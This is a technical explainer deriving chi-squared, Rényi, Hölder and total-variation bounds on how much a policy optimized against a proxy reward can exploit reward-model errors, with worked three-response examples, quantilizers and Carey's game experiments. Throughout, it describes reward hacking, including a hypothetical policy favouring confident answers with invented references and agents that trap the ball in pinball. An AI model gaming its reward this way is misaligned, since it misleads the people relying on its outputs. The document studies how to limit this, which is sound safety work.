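# Chi-squared, Rényi and Hölder bounds on how far a policy can exploit errors in its reward

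## Proxy error, divergences and why the usual bound needs exponential moments

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions for reward, such a rule for choosing responses is called a *policy*. Most developers adjust the policy after its initial training so that people like its responses better. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from the comparisons to score responses, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, draws N responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score.

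The *reference policy*, π0, is the model before optimization, and its outputs define normal behaviour. The *optimized policy*, π, is the model after training or selection for high scores. The *proxy reward* is the score, and the *true reward* is the quality the designer wants. The two differ because the scoring model learned from limited data and from people with biases. The *proxy error*, X, is the proxy reward minus the true reward for one output. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calls it the preference residual. A positive X means the proxy overrates the output.

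Optimizing a policy against a proxy reward tends to find outputs that the proxy overrates. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy drifting away from the responses that the human labels covered, into a region where the reward model is inaccurate. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) set out to explain experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the proxy reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the true reward eventually fell. The standard precaution is to penalize or cap the distance between π and π0, usually measured by KL divergence. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the main purpose of the KL penalty is to limit the damage from reward errors. How much protection a limit on distance gives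 depends on which distance the designer chooses and how large the rare errors get.

### The part of the gain that is not real

Take one prompt with three possible responses. The rewards and probabilities here are invented.

| Response | True reward | Proxy reward | Error X | Probability under π0 | Probability under π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Longer and better | 7 | 6 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
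| Confident, with invented references | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Under π0 the average proxy reward is 5.7, and under π it is 6.9, so the proxy gain is 1.2. Over the same change the average true reward falls from 5.4 to 4.8, a true "gain" of −0.6. The average error accounts for the rest: it rises from 0.3 to 2.1, which is 1.8. That rise is the *exploited error*, and since proxy reward equals true reward plus X for every single output, the averages must add up too:

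proxy gain = true gain + exploited error, or 1.2 = −0.6 + 1.8.

The identity needs no assumptions about the reward model, and it shows that errors do harm only when their average differs between the two policies. If the reward model rated every response ten points higher, the average error would rise by ten points under both policies and the exploited error would still be 1.8.

A designer can measure the proxy gain but not the other two terms. A ceiling on the exploited error would therefore be valuable, because the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus that ceiling. If some theorem had guaranteed that the exploited error could not exceed 1, a proxy gain of 1.2 would have meant a true gain of at least 0.2. (No such theorem could hold here, of course, since the exploited error is 1.8.)

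### Measuring the distance between the policies

All the relevant distances are defined using the *density ratio* w, the probability of an output under π divided by its probability under π0. Optimization made the first of the three responses half as likely (w = 0.5), left the second unchanged (w = 1) and made the third four times as likely (w = 4). The mean of w under π0 is always 1. The mean of X under π equals the mean of w·X under π0, so we can use w to convert a mean under one policy into a mean under the other.

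The divergences differ in how heavily they charge for large values of w.

| Quantity | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | average of log w under π | 0.3·log 0.5 + 0.3·log 1 + 0.4·log 4 | 0.35 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence, χ² | average of (w − 1)² under π0 | 0.6·0.25 + 0.3·0 + 0.1·9 | 1.05 |
| Coverage coefficient, C | average of w under π | 0.3·0.5 + 0.3·1 + 0.4·4 | 2.05 |
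| Rényi divergence of order 2 | log of the average of w² under π0 | log 2.05 | 0.72 |
| Rényi divergence of order 3 | half the log of the average of w³ under π0 | ½·log 6.775 | 0.96 |

Logarithms are natural, so the unit of KL is the nat (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The general Rényi divergence of order p is the log of the average of w to the power p under π0, divided by p − 1. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collect its properties. It tends to KL as p tends to 1, never decreases as p grows, and at infinite order equals the log of the largest density ratio, here log 4 or 1.39. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). Putting these facts together gives a chain that holds for any two policies:

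KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) ≤ χ².

In the example, this is 0.35 ≤ 0.72 ≤ 1.05. A limit on χ² is therefore also a limit on KL, but a limit on KL can still allow a very large χ². Suppose π0 produces some response once in a million times and π produces it once in a hundred, with the probabilities of all other responses scaled down proportionally. Then w is 10,000 for that response. KL is only 0.08 nats, because the logarithm shrinks 10,000 to about 9 and π produces the response only 1% of the time. But χ² is about 100, because it squares the ratio.

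The coverage coefficient comes from learning theory, where it measures how well data from π0 represent the behaviour of π. It is low when π0 often produces what π produces. It carries the same information as χ²: averaging w under π is the same as averaging w² under π0, and since w has mean 1 under π0, that average is 1 plus the variance of w. Hence

C = 1 + χ².

Some authors, including Huang, Zhan and colleagues, define χ² with a factor of one half, so their relation is C = 1 + 2χ². The formulas here omit this factor. If π gives positive probability to something that π0 never produces, every quantity in the table is infinite.

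### Moments and tails

The other ingredient is the size of the errors under π0. X has mean μ and standard deviation σ under π0. In the example, μ is 0.3, the variance σ² is 3.81 and σ is about 1.95. The *moment of order q* is the average of the absolute error to the power q, and the variance is the second moment taken around the mean. Theorists often work with the plain second moment. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the quality of a reward model by its mean squared error under the reference policy, which is σ² + μ², or 3.9 in the example. Higher-order moments give more weight to rare, very large errors. If a moment is finite, so are all moments of lower order.

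The *moment-generating function*, the average of exp(tX) as a function of t, is much more sensitive to large errors. For positive t, an error of 10 contributes exp(10t) and an error of 100 contributes exp(100t), so the average is finite only if large positive errors become rare at least exponentially fast.

Three standard distributions show the range:

- **Normal error**, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, exceeds 10 with probability of about 8 in 10²⁴. The average of exp(tX) is exp(t²/2), finite for every t.
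- **Lognormal error**, the exponential of such a normal variable, exceeds 10 about 1% of the time. Its moment of order q is exp(q²/2), so every moment is finite. Yet the average of exp(tX) is infinite for every positive t, since the lognormal density shrinks more slowly than exp(tx) grows.
- **Power-law error**, for which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ once x is above 1, exceeds 10 one time in a thousand. Further out it overtakes the lognormal: an error above 1,000 is about 400 times as likely. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance 0.75, but its third moment is infinite, and so is the average of exp(tX) for every positive t.

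An error is *heavy-tailed* when, like the last two, its moment-generating function is infinite for every positive t. (Kwa and colleagues use a marginally stricter condition, which both examples also meet.) The lognormal is heavy-tailed even though all its moments are finite. The label covers a wide range of tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses a parameter θ that equals 2 for tails like the normal's, 1 for exponential tails and less than 1 for heavy tails. The lognormal and the power law have heavier tails than any on that scale.

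A language model with a finite context window has finitely many outputs, so the errors in its reward have a maximum and, strictly speaking, cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers. That seems the right definition, since an error can have a maximum and still be very large. Whether actual reward models have such errors is an empirical question, and their own evidence suggested otherwise. Scores from the reward model Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 responses by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. However, they tested only one modest model, and they measured its rewards rather than its errors.

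### The KL bound

An inequality that limits an average under π by a divergence between π and π0, together with some property of the quantity under π0, is a *change-of-measure bound*. Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities*, tabulate a dozen or so. The best known uses KL and goes back to Kullback for finite sets and to Donsker and Varadhan in general. For any positive t,

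t · (mean of X under π) ≤ KL + log(mean of exp(tX) under π0).

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives a one-line proof that shows where the exponential comes from. The proof constructs a third policy by multiplying the probability of each output under π0 by exp(tX) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The rescaling constant is the mean of exp(tX) under π0. The KL divergence from this third policy to π equals the right-hand side of the inequality minus the left-hand side. A KL divergence is never negative, so the inequality follows. The bound is exact when π is the third policy, so no better bound can be made from KL and the mean of exp(tX) at that t.

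The third policy, which reweights outputs exponentially, also arises outside the proof. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recall that the policy maximizing the usual RLHF objective, proxy reward minus λ times KL, has exactly this form, with the proxy reward divided by λ in place of tX.

Subtracting tμ from both sides and dividing by t turns the inequality into a limit on exploited error:

exploited error ≤ [KL + log(mean of exp(t(X − μ)) under π0)] / t.

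We can choose t freely. In the three-response example, t = 0.3 is close to the best choice and gives a limit of 2.04, compared with an actual exploited error of 1.8. The bound is rather good, but computing it required the whole distribution of X.

With less information, the usual route is to assume that the error is *sub-Gaussian*, which means that its exponential averages are no larger than those of some normal distribution. Formally, there is a number s, the sub-Gaussian scale, such that the log of the mean of exp(t(X − μ)) is at most t²s²/2 for every t. The best choice of t then gives

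exploited error ≤ s√(2·KL).

Mroueh proves this for the average of a reward, and the same argument applies to the error. If the error is normal, s is its standard deviation σ, and the bound becomes σ√(2·KL). The bound usually appears in this form, though many papers use σ for the sub-Gaussian scale of any distribution. The policy can gain at most 2σ from errors at 2 nats of KL and at most 4σ at 8 nats, and the bound goes to zero as KL does.

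The σ in that formula is not always the ordinary standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.95 and KL is 0.35, so σ√(2·KL) would be 1.63, which is less than the exploited error of 1.8. A small chance of a large positive error makes s bigger than the standard deviation. For any bounded error, half its range is a safe value of s, by an inequality of Hoeffding's. Here that is 3.5, which gives a valid but loose limit of 2.9. Even this fallback is doubtful for actual reward models, which typically end in a linear layer and so have no built-in maximum, as Mroueh points out.

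Mroueh also relaxes the sub-Gaussian condition to cover "sub-gamma" errors, whose tails may be as heavy as an exponential distribution's. This adds a term proportional to KL, so the bound grows faster but still goes to zero as KL does. The method cannot go much further, because every version needs the average of exp(tX) to be finite for at least one positive t, and for a heavy-tailed error there is no such t. The right-hand side is then infinite whatever the KL, so the inequality puts no limit on the error. A better proof would not help, because Kwa and colleagues construct policies with almost no KL and an arbitrarily large average error.

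Finite exponential averages are a strong assumption to make about an error that nobody can observe directly. Finite variance is a weaker assumption, and Ohnishi and Honorio's table includes χ² inequalities that require nothing more. What can a designer guarantee about the exploited error when only its variance, or one other moment, is known to be finite?

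## The variance bound of Hammersley, Chapman and Robbins

If the reward error has finite variance under the reference policy, then limiting the trained policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference also limits how much error it can exploit. This follows from an inequality that Hammersley published in 1950 to give a lower bound on the variance of estimators.

John Hammersley, then at Oxford, wanted to estimate the molecular weight of insulin, which he took to be a whole number. Grimmett and Welsh, in *John Michael Hammersley*, think the problem may have reached him through his work as a statistical consultant to the university's scientists. Suppose he has n measurements, each equal to the true weight plus normal noise with standard deviation s. If the true weight could be any real number, the Cramér–Rao inequality would show that an unbiased estimator, one that is right on average whatever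 the true value is, has a variance of at least s²/n. But the proof differentiates with respect to the true value, which is impossible when that value must be a whole number. The bound is in fact false for whole numbers. With 25 measurements and s = 1, it equals 0.04, but rounding the average measurement to the nearest integer gives an unbiased estimator with a variance of only about 0.012.

Hammersley therefore extended the Cramér–Rao inequality to cases where the possible true values form a list rather than a continuum, as Choirat and Seri (2012) recount in *Estimation in Discrete Parameter Models*. A year later Chapman and Robbins (1951), in *Minimum Variance Estimation Without Regularity Assumptions*, derived the same kind of bound with no smoothness assumptions at all. Their bound is at least as strong as Cramér–Rao's and sometimes stronger. The trick is to compare two possible true values,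 θ and θ′, that lie a finite distance apart:

variance of the estimator under θ ≥ (θ′ − θ)² / χ².

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the distributions of the data under θ′ and under θ. If the two values produce nearly the same data, an estimator that is right on average for both must react strongly to small differences in the data, so its variance must be large. For 25 measurements and two weights one unit apart, χ² is about e²⁵, and the inequality gives a lower bound on the variance of about 10⁻¹¹. This bound is correct but not very useful, and Khan (2003) improved on it considerably in *A note on Hammersley's inequality for estimating the normal integer mean*. Statisticians still use the inequality in this direction. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) applies it along a grid of closely spaced means, in a proof that avoids differentiation.

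### From estimators to reward errors

Nothing in the inequality requires an estimator or a parameter. For any quantity and any two distributions, the squared shift in the quantity's mean, divided by its variance under the first distribution, is at most χ². So any two of the three numbers constrain the third. Hammersley knew the shift and the divergence and wanted the variance. Nishiyama and Sason (2020), in *On Relations Between the Relative Entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications*, start from means and variances and want a lower bound on a divergence. A designer worried about reward errors has σ and χ², and wants to know how far the mean error can move:

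exploited error ≤ σ√χ².

The proof takes five lines. All averages are under π0.

1. The exploited error is the average of wX minus the average of X.
2. That equals the average of (w − 1)X.
3. It also equals the average of (w − 1)(X − μ). Since w has mean 1, the average of (w − 1)μ is zero, and subtracting it changes nothing.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Here these are the square root of the average of (w − 1)² and the square root of the average of (X − μ)².
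5. By definition, the first of these is √χ² and the second is σ.

The quantity in line 3 is the covariance of w and X. Ohnishi and Honorio use this form to set up their proof of a more general inequality. The exploited error is therefore exactly σ√χ² times the correlation between w and X under π0. The bound is loose to the extent that π changes probabilities for reasons unrelated to the error.

The three-response example from the previous section gives these numbers:

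| Response | Probability under π0 | w − 1 | X − μ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.15 |
| Longer and better | 0.3 | 0 | −1.3 | 0 |
| Confident, with invented references | 0.1 | 3 | 5.7 | 17.1 |

The average product is 0.6·0.15 + 0.1·17.1 = 1.8, the exploited error. The limit is 1.95 × 1.02, or 2.00, so the correlation is 0.9. The KL bound, which needed the whole distribution of X, gave 2.04. This limit needs only the standard deviation. Neither limit would have reassured the designer much. The proxy gain was 1.2, so a limit of 2.00 shows only that the true reward fell by no more than 0.8. (It fell by 0.6.)

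When the policy changes little, so that every density ratio is close to 1, χ² is about twice the KL divergence, as Nishiyama and Sason note. The new bound σ√χ² is then about σ√(2·KL). This is the KL bound for normal errors, but now σ is the ordinary standard deviation and the errors can have any distribution with a finite variance. The two formulas no longer agree when π makes some rare output much more common.

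### Why the error has to be centred

It is tempting to skip line 3 and apply Cauchy–Schwarz directly to the average of wX. This gives an older inequality, which Ohnishi and Honorio also list:

mean of X under π ≤ √((1 + χ²) · E[X²]),

where E[X²] is the mean squared error under π0. The inequality is correct, but it limits the mean error itself rather than the change in it. If π = π0, then χ² is 0 and the right-hand side is √E[X²]. In the example that is 1.97. Subtracting μ = 0.3 leaves a "limit" of 1.67 on an exploited error that is zero, because the policy has not changed.

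Constant errors loosen the uncentred bound. For the optimized policy in the example, this bound limits the exploited error to 2.53. If the reward model rated every response ten points higher, the limit would rise to 4.71, but the exploited error and the centred bound of 2.00 would not change. The centred bound is never worse than the uncentred one, since μ + σ√χ² is always at most √((1 + χ²)(μ² + σ²)).

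A designer who knows only the mean squared error can still use the centred version. The variance is never larger than E[X²], so the exploited error is at most √(χ² · E[X²]), and this bound goes to zero as π approaches π0.

### Policies that reach the limit

Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when one factor is a constant multiple of the other. So the worst policy for a given χ² is the one whose density ratio rises in a straight line with the error:

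w = 1 + t(X − μ)/σ, for some t > 0.

This w averages 1, as required. The average of (w − 1)² is t², so √χ² = t. The exploited error is the average of t(X − μ)²/σ, which is tσ, so the policy attains the limit.

In the example, the policy π had √χ² = 1.02. Setting t to this value gives the worst policy with the same χ², which assigns the three responses probabilities of 0.506, 0.095 and 0.399. Its exploited error is 2.00, compared with 1.8 for π. Both policies produce the invented references about 40% of the time. But the worst policy takes most of the added probability from the longer and better response, which the proxy underrates, while π took it all from the short one.

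The formula fails when t is large enough to make w negative for some output, since probabilities can't be negative. This happens when t exceeds σ divided by the distance from μ down to the smallest error, which here is 1.95/1.3, or 1.50. Above this value, the worst policy never produces the underrated outputs. Its density ratio w is the larger of zero and a + bX, with a and b chosen so that w averages 1 and χ² has the permitted value, and its exploited error is less than σ√χ². At χ² = 4, the worst policy never produces the longer response and produces the invented references 70% of the time. Its exploited error is 3.88, against a limit of 3.90. At χ² = 9, it produces only invented references, and its exploited error is 5.7, against a limit of 5.86. No policy on these three responses can have a larger exploited error.

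The shortfall is small here, but it can be large. Normal errors have no minimum, so the cutoff always applies to some outputs, though these are very rare when t is small. At χ² = 100, the variance bound allows an exploited error of 10σ. But KL is at most log(1 + χ²), or 4.6 nats, so the KL bound for normal errors limits the exploited error to about 3σ. A designer who knew that the errors were normal could therefore get a much tighter limit by using the KL bound.

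A designer who knows only σ cannot improve on the bound σ√χ², because some error distributions reach it. Take the policy from the previous section that raised the probability of one response from one in a million to one in a hundred, so that χ² was about 100 and KL only 0.08 nats. Suppose this response has an error of 1,000 and every other response has none. Then σ is 1, and the exploited error is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which equals σ√χ². (The formula σ√(2·KL) would have given 0.4.) When the error takes only two values and π scales the probabilities within each group equally, as here, w is always a straight-line function of X. *A Tight Lower Bound for the Hellinger Distance with Given Means* (2020) states the general result that two-point distributions attain the bound.

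σ and the KL divergence together can't bound the exploited error, because the error can be made larger and rarer while σ stays fixed. According to Nishiyama and Sason, the KL divergence can be arbitrarily close to zero even when the two means and the variance under π0 are fixed. Their argument uses two-point distributions of this kind and lets the variance under π grow without limit.

The bound is also tight when the two policies are fixed and the error varies, because an error proportional to w − 1 always attains equality. *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch* (2023) accordingly writes χ² as the largest value, over all functions of the output, of the squared shift in the mean divided by the variance under π0. Its square root is therefore the largest number of standard deviations under π0 by which the mean of any function of the output can shift between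 π0 and π. Limiting χ² seems sensible because a designer does not know which function the error is.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Ohnishi and Honorio also derive two bounds that add the divergence to the size of the error. Applied to X, they become

exploited error ≤ χ² + σ²/4 (their Lemma 2), and

exploited error ≤ χ² + (σ² + μ²)/4 (their Lemma 3).

To prove the first, they look for the density ratio that maximizes the average of wX − (w − 1)² under π0, subject to w having mean 1. For an actual policy, this average is its mean error minus its χ². The maximum is at w = 1 + (X − μ)/2, which is the straight-line policy again with t = σ/2, and its value there is μ + σ²/4. So the mean error minus χ² is at most μ + σ²/4 for every policy, and rearranging gives the lemma. They do not require w to be non-negative. That is harmless, because admitting impossible candidates can only raise the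 maximum. The second bound also drops the requirement that w have mean 1, which makes it looser by μ²/4. (Their text gives the difference as μ², without the quarter.)

For the policy in the example, the first bound gives 1.05 + 0.95 = 2.00, which matches the product form to two decimals only by coincidence. The additive bound adds a pure number, χ², to a variance in squared reward points, so it depends on the units of the reward. If the designer multiplied all the scores by ten, the exploited error would be 18 and the product form would give 20, but the additive bound would give 96.

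The remedy is to apply the lemma to X/λ instead of X, where λ is any positive number, and then multiply through by λ:

exploited error ≤ λχ² + σ²/(4λ).

The best choice is λ = σ/(2√χ²). Each term then equals σ√χ²/2, so their sum is the product form, σ√χ². The same rescaling turns the second lemma's bound into √(χ² · E[X²]).

The additive form is still useful for training. Since the true gain is the proxy gain minus the exploited error, it is at least

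proxy gain − λχ² − σ²/(4λ).

The last term does not depend on the policy, so training a policy to maximize the proxy reward minus λχ² also maximizes a guaranteed minimum for the true gain. But the developer has to fix λ in advance, and a poor choice makes that minimum low.

### What the designer has to know

The proof does not use the true reward, so the error need not be independent of it. In the example, the two have a correlation of −0.82 under π0 because the proxy overrates the worst response most. The error can also be unbounded and heavy-tailed, provided that its variance is finite. The bound applies however the developer obtained π, so it covers both a policy trained by reinforcement learning and one that picks the best of several samples.

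With many prompts, the same proof works prompt by prompt. The density ratio has mean 1 for each prompt, so line 3 can subtract that prompt's mean error. The bound then uses the χ² and the error variance within each prompt, both averaged over prompts. If a reward model overrates all answers about chemistry by five points, that error does no damage as long as the mix of prompts stays the same.

The bound requires π0 to give some probability to everything that π produces. Otherwise χ² is infinite. A language model usually gives every string of tokens a positive probability, so the condition holds, but χ² can still be too large for the bound to be of much use. If a response had a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under π0 and π produced it once in a thousand times, χ² would be about 10²⁴.

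σ is harder to obtain because it depends on the true reward. The designer has to estimate it, for example by having careful judges rate a sample of outputs from π0. When large errors are rare, such a sample can mislead. In the one-in-a-million case above, a sample of 10,000 outputs would miss the bad response 99 times in 100, and the designer would then estimate σ as zero. A safe upper limit on σ has to come from outside the sample, for example from a cap on the reward. Some errors have no finite variance, and for these the designer needs a bound that uses a lower moment.

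## Bounds from other moments with Hölder's inequality and Rényi divergence

Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x^1.5 once x is above 1. This error has a mean of 3 but an infinite variance, so the variance bound puts no limit on how much of it a policy can exploit. But the proof of that bound used the variance in only one step, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and a more general inequality can take over there. Hölder's inequality says that for any quantities A and B, and any p and q above 1 with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

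average of |AB| ≤ (average of |A|^p)^(1/p) · (average of |B|^q)^(1/q).

Cauchy–Schwarz is Hölder's inequality with p = q = 2. A designer can choose a different q to suit the error, which fixes p at q/(q − 1). The error above has finite q-th moments only for q below 1.5, so p must be above 3.

### Two forms of the bound

The exploited error is the average of (w − 1)(X − μ) under π0. Applying Hölder's inequality to this product gives the centred form, which Ohnishi and Honorio prove as their Lemma 12:

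exploited error ≤ (average of |w − 1|^p)^(1/p) · (average of |X − μ|^q)^(1/q).

The average of |w − 1|^p plays the part of χ², and equals it at p = 2.

The other form starts from the mean of |X| under π, which is the average of w|X| under π0. Hölder's inequality now produces the average of w^p, and by the definition of Rényi divergence this is exp((p − 1)·D_p), where D_p is the divergence of order p. Taking the p-th root gives

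mean of |X| under π ≤ exp(((p − 1)/p)·D_p) · (average of |X|^q)^(1/q).

Since (p − 1)/p = 1/q, the first factor is exp(D_p/q). *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) credits the inequality to Bégin and colleagues and repeats the Hölder proof. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* uses a Rényi divergence as a training penalty.

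Replacing X with X − μ in the Rényi form also gives a bound on the exploited error, but this bound, like the uncentred one in the previous section, doesn't go to zero as π approaches π0. The centred form is therefore better for small changes of policy. For large changes the choice hardly matters, because the first factors of the two forms never differ by more than 1.

Atar and Merhav (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Applications of the Logarithmic Probability Comparison Bound*, point out that the Rényi inequality is tight, meaning that for any given error some policy attains equality. That policy's density ratio w is proportional to |X|^(q − 1). (Their formula amounts to the power q, but equality requires q − 1.) The ratio grows in proportion to the size of the error at q = 2, with its cube at q = 4, and only with its square root at q = 1.5.

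The Rényi form also has a version that needs no moments. Let X be 1 for some set of bad outputs and 0 for everything else. The inequality becomes

probability under π ≤ (exp(D_p) · probability under π0)^(1/q).

Atar and Merhav use this version to estimate how often a communication system fails, and *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) states it for every order up to infinity. Suppose π0 produces a disastrous output once in a million times and the designer limits the Rényi divergence to log 100, or 4.6 nats. If the limit applies to the divergence of order 2, π can produce a disastrous output at most once in 100 times. This maximum falls to about once in 460 times for order 3 and once in 10,000 for infinite order.

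### Weaker assumptions need stricter limits

The table gives the limits that five choices of q imply for the three-response example, where the exploited error is 1.8 and the mean of |X| under π is 2.7.

| q | p | What must be finite for the error | What the designer limits | Limit on exploited error (centred form) | Limit on mean of \|X\| (Rényi form) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | mean absolute error | largest density ratio | 3.42 | 3.60 |
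| 1.5 | 3 | moment of order 1.5 | average of \|w − 1\|³, or D₃ | 2.16 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 2 | variance | χ², or D₂ | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 4/3 | fourth moment | average of \|w − 1\|^(4/3), or D₄⸝₃ | 2.38 | 3.81 |
| unbounded | 1 | largest absolute error | average of \|w − 1\| | 3.42 | 6.00 |

Going up the table, the designer assumes less about the error and has to restrict the policy more. The three-response example is too mild to show how much more, so take again the policy that raises one response from one in a million to one in a hundred. Suppose that only this response has any error, and that the error's moment of a given order is 1. The error can then be at most about 32 for order 4, 1,000 for order 2, 10,000 for order 1.5 and a million for order 1. The policy produces the response 1% of the time, so the exploited error is at most a hundredth of these figures, or about 0.32, 10, 100 and 10,000.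 These are also approximately the first factors in the centred form at p = 4/3, 2, 3 and infinity. A designer can therefore tolerate this policy if they assume a modest fourth moment, but has to forbid it if they assume only a modest mean absolute error.

Two of the bounds in the table can be tightened. Since w − 1 averages zero, the centred proof works with any constant in place of μ, and μ is guaranteed to be the best choice only at q = 2. At q = 1 the best constant is the median error, here 0, which lowers the bound from 3.42 to 2.70. At q = ∞ it is the midpoint between the smallest and largest errors, here 2.5, which lowers the bound from 3.42 to 2.10.

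### A cap on the density ratio

At the top of the table the designer caps the density ratio itself: no output may become more than M times as likely as it was under π0. A direct argument does better here than Hölder's inequality. Only outputs with errors above μ can raise the mean error. The cap lets π multiply their contribution by at most M, and under π0 they contribute exactly half of the mean absolute deviation, because the deviations above and below the mean cancel. So

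exploited error ≤ (M/2) · (average of |X − μ|).

In the example, M is 4 and the mean absolute deviation, the average of |X − μ|, is 1.14, so the bound is 2.28. The error at the start of this section has infinite variance but a finite mean absolute deviation, so the same formula applies to it.

Jessica Taylor proposed a policy of this kind in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the outputs of π0 by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction f, keeping their relative probabilities. If an output straddles the boundary, only the part of its probability that fits is included. Outputs inside the top fraction become 1/f times as likely as under π0, and the rest never appear. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma that no output becomes more than 1/f times as likely, so a quantilizer is the case M = 1/f.

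Here are three quantilizers for the three-response example, where π0 has an average proxy reward of 5.7 and an average true reward of 5.4.

| f | Short | Longer | Invented references | Proxy gain | True gain | Exploited error | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.14 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.28 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.3 | −2.4 | 5.7 | 5.70 |

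The mildest quantilizer improves the true reward. The most aggressive one produces only invented references, and its exploited error equals the limit. The middle one has the same largest density ratio as the optimized policy from the earlier sections, but it improves on that policy's proxy gain of 1.2 and true gain of −0.6. Its proxy gain is higher because a quantilizer has the highest proxy reward of all policies under its cap. It gives the top-scoring outputs the largest ratio allowed until no probability is left. The higher true gain depends partly on the numbers in the example.

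Taylor stated the guarantee as a bound on harm that the proxy ignores. If this harm is never negative, the quantilizer's average harm is at most 1/f times that of π0. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the factor as 10 for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. The designer doesn't have to describe the harm, but must be confident that π0 does little of it. The cap is also necessary, because if some output became more than 1/f times as likely, all the harm might come from that output and the guarantee would fail.

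Van Erven and Harremoës show that restricting a distribution to a set of probability f gives a Rényi divergence of log(1/f) at every order. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% therefore has a divergence of 4.6 nats, whether we measure KL, order 2 or infinite order. Since Rényi divergence never decreases with the order, no other policy with 4.6 nats of KL can have a smaller divergence at any higher order. The policy with the one-in-a-million response has only 0.08 nats of KL but 9.2 nats at infinite order.

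### Where quantilizers fail

Carey considered a designer who knows less about the error, only that its average under π0 is at most some number k. If the proxy can underrate outputs by at most a fixed amount, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. If the proxy can underrate without limit but overrate only by a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either copying π0 or maximizing the proxy, never from a quantilizer in between. If both kinds of error are unlimited, only copying π0 has any guarantee.

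This is consistent with the bound above, which allows errors of both signs but assumes that the average *absolute* error is small. If only the average signed error is small, huge underratings can cancel equally huge overratings, and a quantilizer may pick out the overratings. A small average absolute error rules this out. MIRI notes the same weakness, saying that quantilizers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

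MIRI also lists repeated games as a problem. Rényi divergences add up over independent decisions, so an agent that samples from its top tenth ten times in a row reaches 23 nats and can make some sequences of choices ten billion times as likely. Total harm still grows at most tenfold if harms add up across decisions, but a harm that depends on one particular combination of choices could become ten billion times as likely. For a language model, this is a reason to rank whole responses instead of sampling each token from the top tenth of candidates.

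Carey also ran experiments on three games, using human demonstrations as π0. In the first, the goal was to drive a car to the finish line quickly, and the proxy was the car's rightward displacement. In the second, the goal was to move a hopping robot forward, and the proxy was its forward lean. The third was pinball, where the proxy was the score and players could cheat by trapping the ball. In all three, agents trained by reinforcement learning scored well on the proxy and badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers beat them. In the hopping task, a quantilizer trained on the top 1% of demonstrations did substantially better than plain imitation, but those trained on larger fractions did not. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

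These results are weak evidence against the theory, because the trained agents only approximated quantilizers. Pinball, for example, had 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% is about four games. The results do show that quantilizers are difficult to approximate. In a 2026 reply to readers of the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, an author described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem. Sampling avoids training when f is not too small. For f = 0.1, one can draw a large batch from π0 and pick at random from its top tenth. For f of one in a million, the batch would need at least about a million samples.

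### Bounded errors and total variation

At the bottom of the table, the designer assumes the most about the error, namely that it has a smallest and a largest value. The matching restriction on the policy is very mild. *Total variation* is half the average of |w − 1| under π0, or equivalently the total probability that π moves from some outputs to others. In the example it is 0.3. Ohnishi and Honorio's Lemma 4 covers quantities between 0 and 1, and rescaling it to an error with range R (the largest value minus the smallest) gives

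exploited error ≤ R · total variation.

Here that is 7 × 0.3 = 2.1, the same as the centred bound with the midpoint as its constant. Moving probability from the most underrated output to the most overrated one reaches this bound. The Rényi form is useless as p tends to 1, because its first factor also tends to 1 (if KL is finite), which leaves only the trivial statement that the mean absolute error under π is at most the largest absolute error.

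Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most √(KL/2). (Van Erven and Harremoës credit Gilardoni with generalizing it to Rényi divergence.) Substituting this gives R√(KL/2), the KL bound for bounded errors from the first section. That bound was 2.9 in the example, so measuring total variation directly gives a tighter one. But all of these bounds grow with R, and a reward model's errors may have an enormous range even if large errors are rare.

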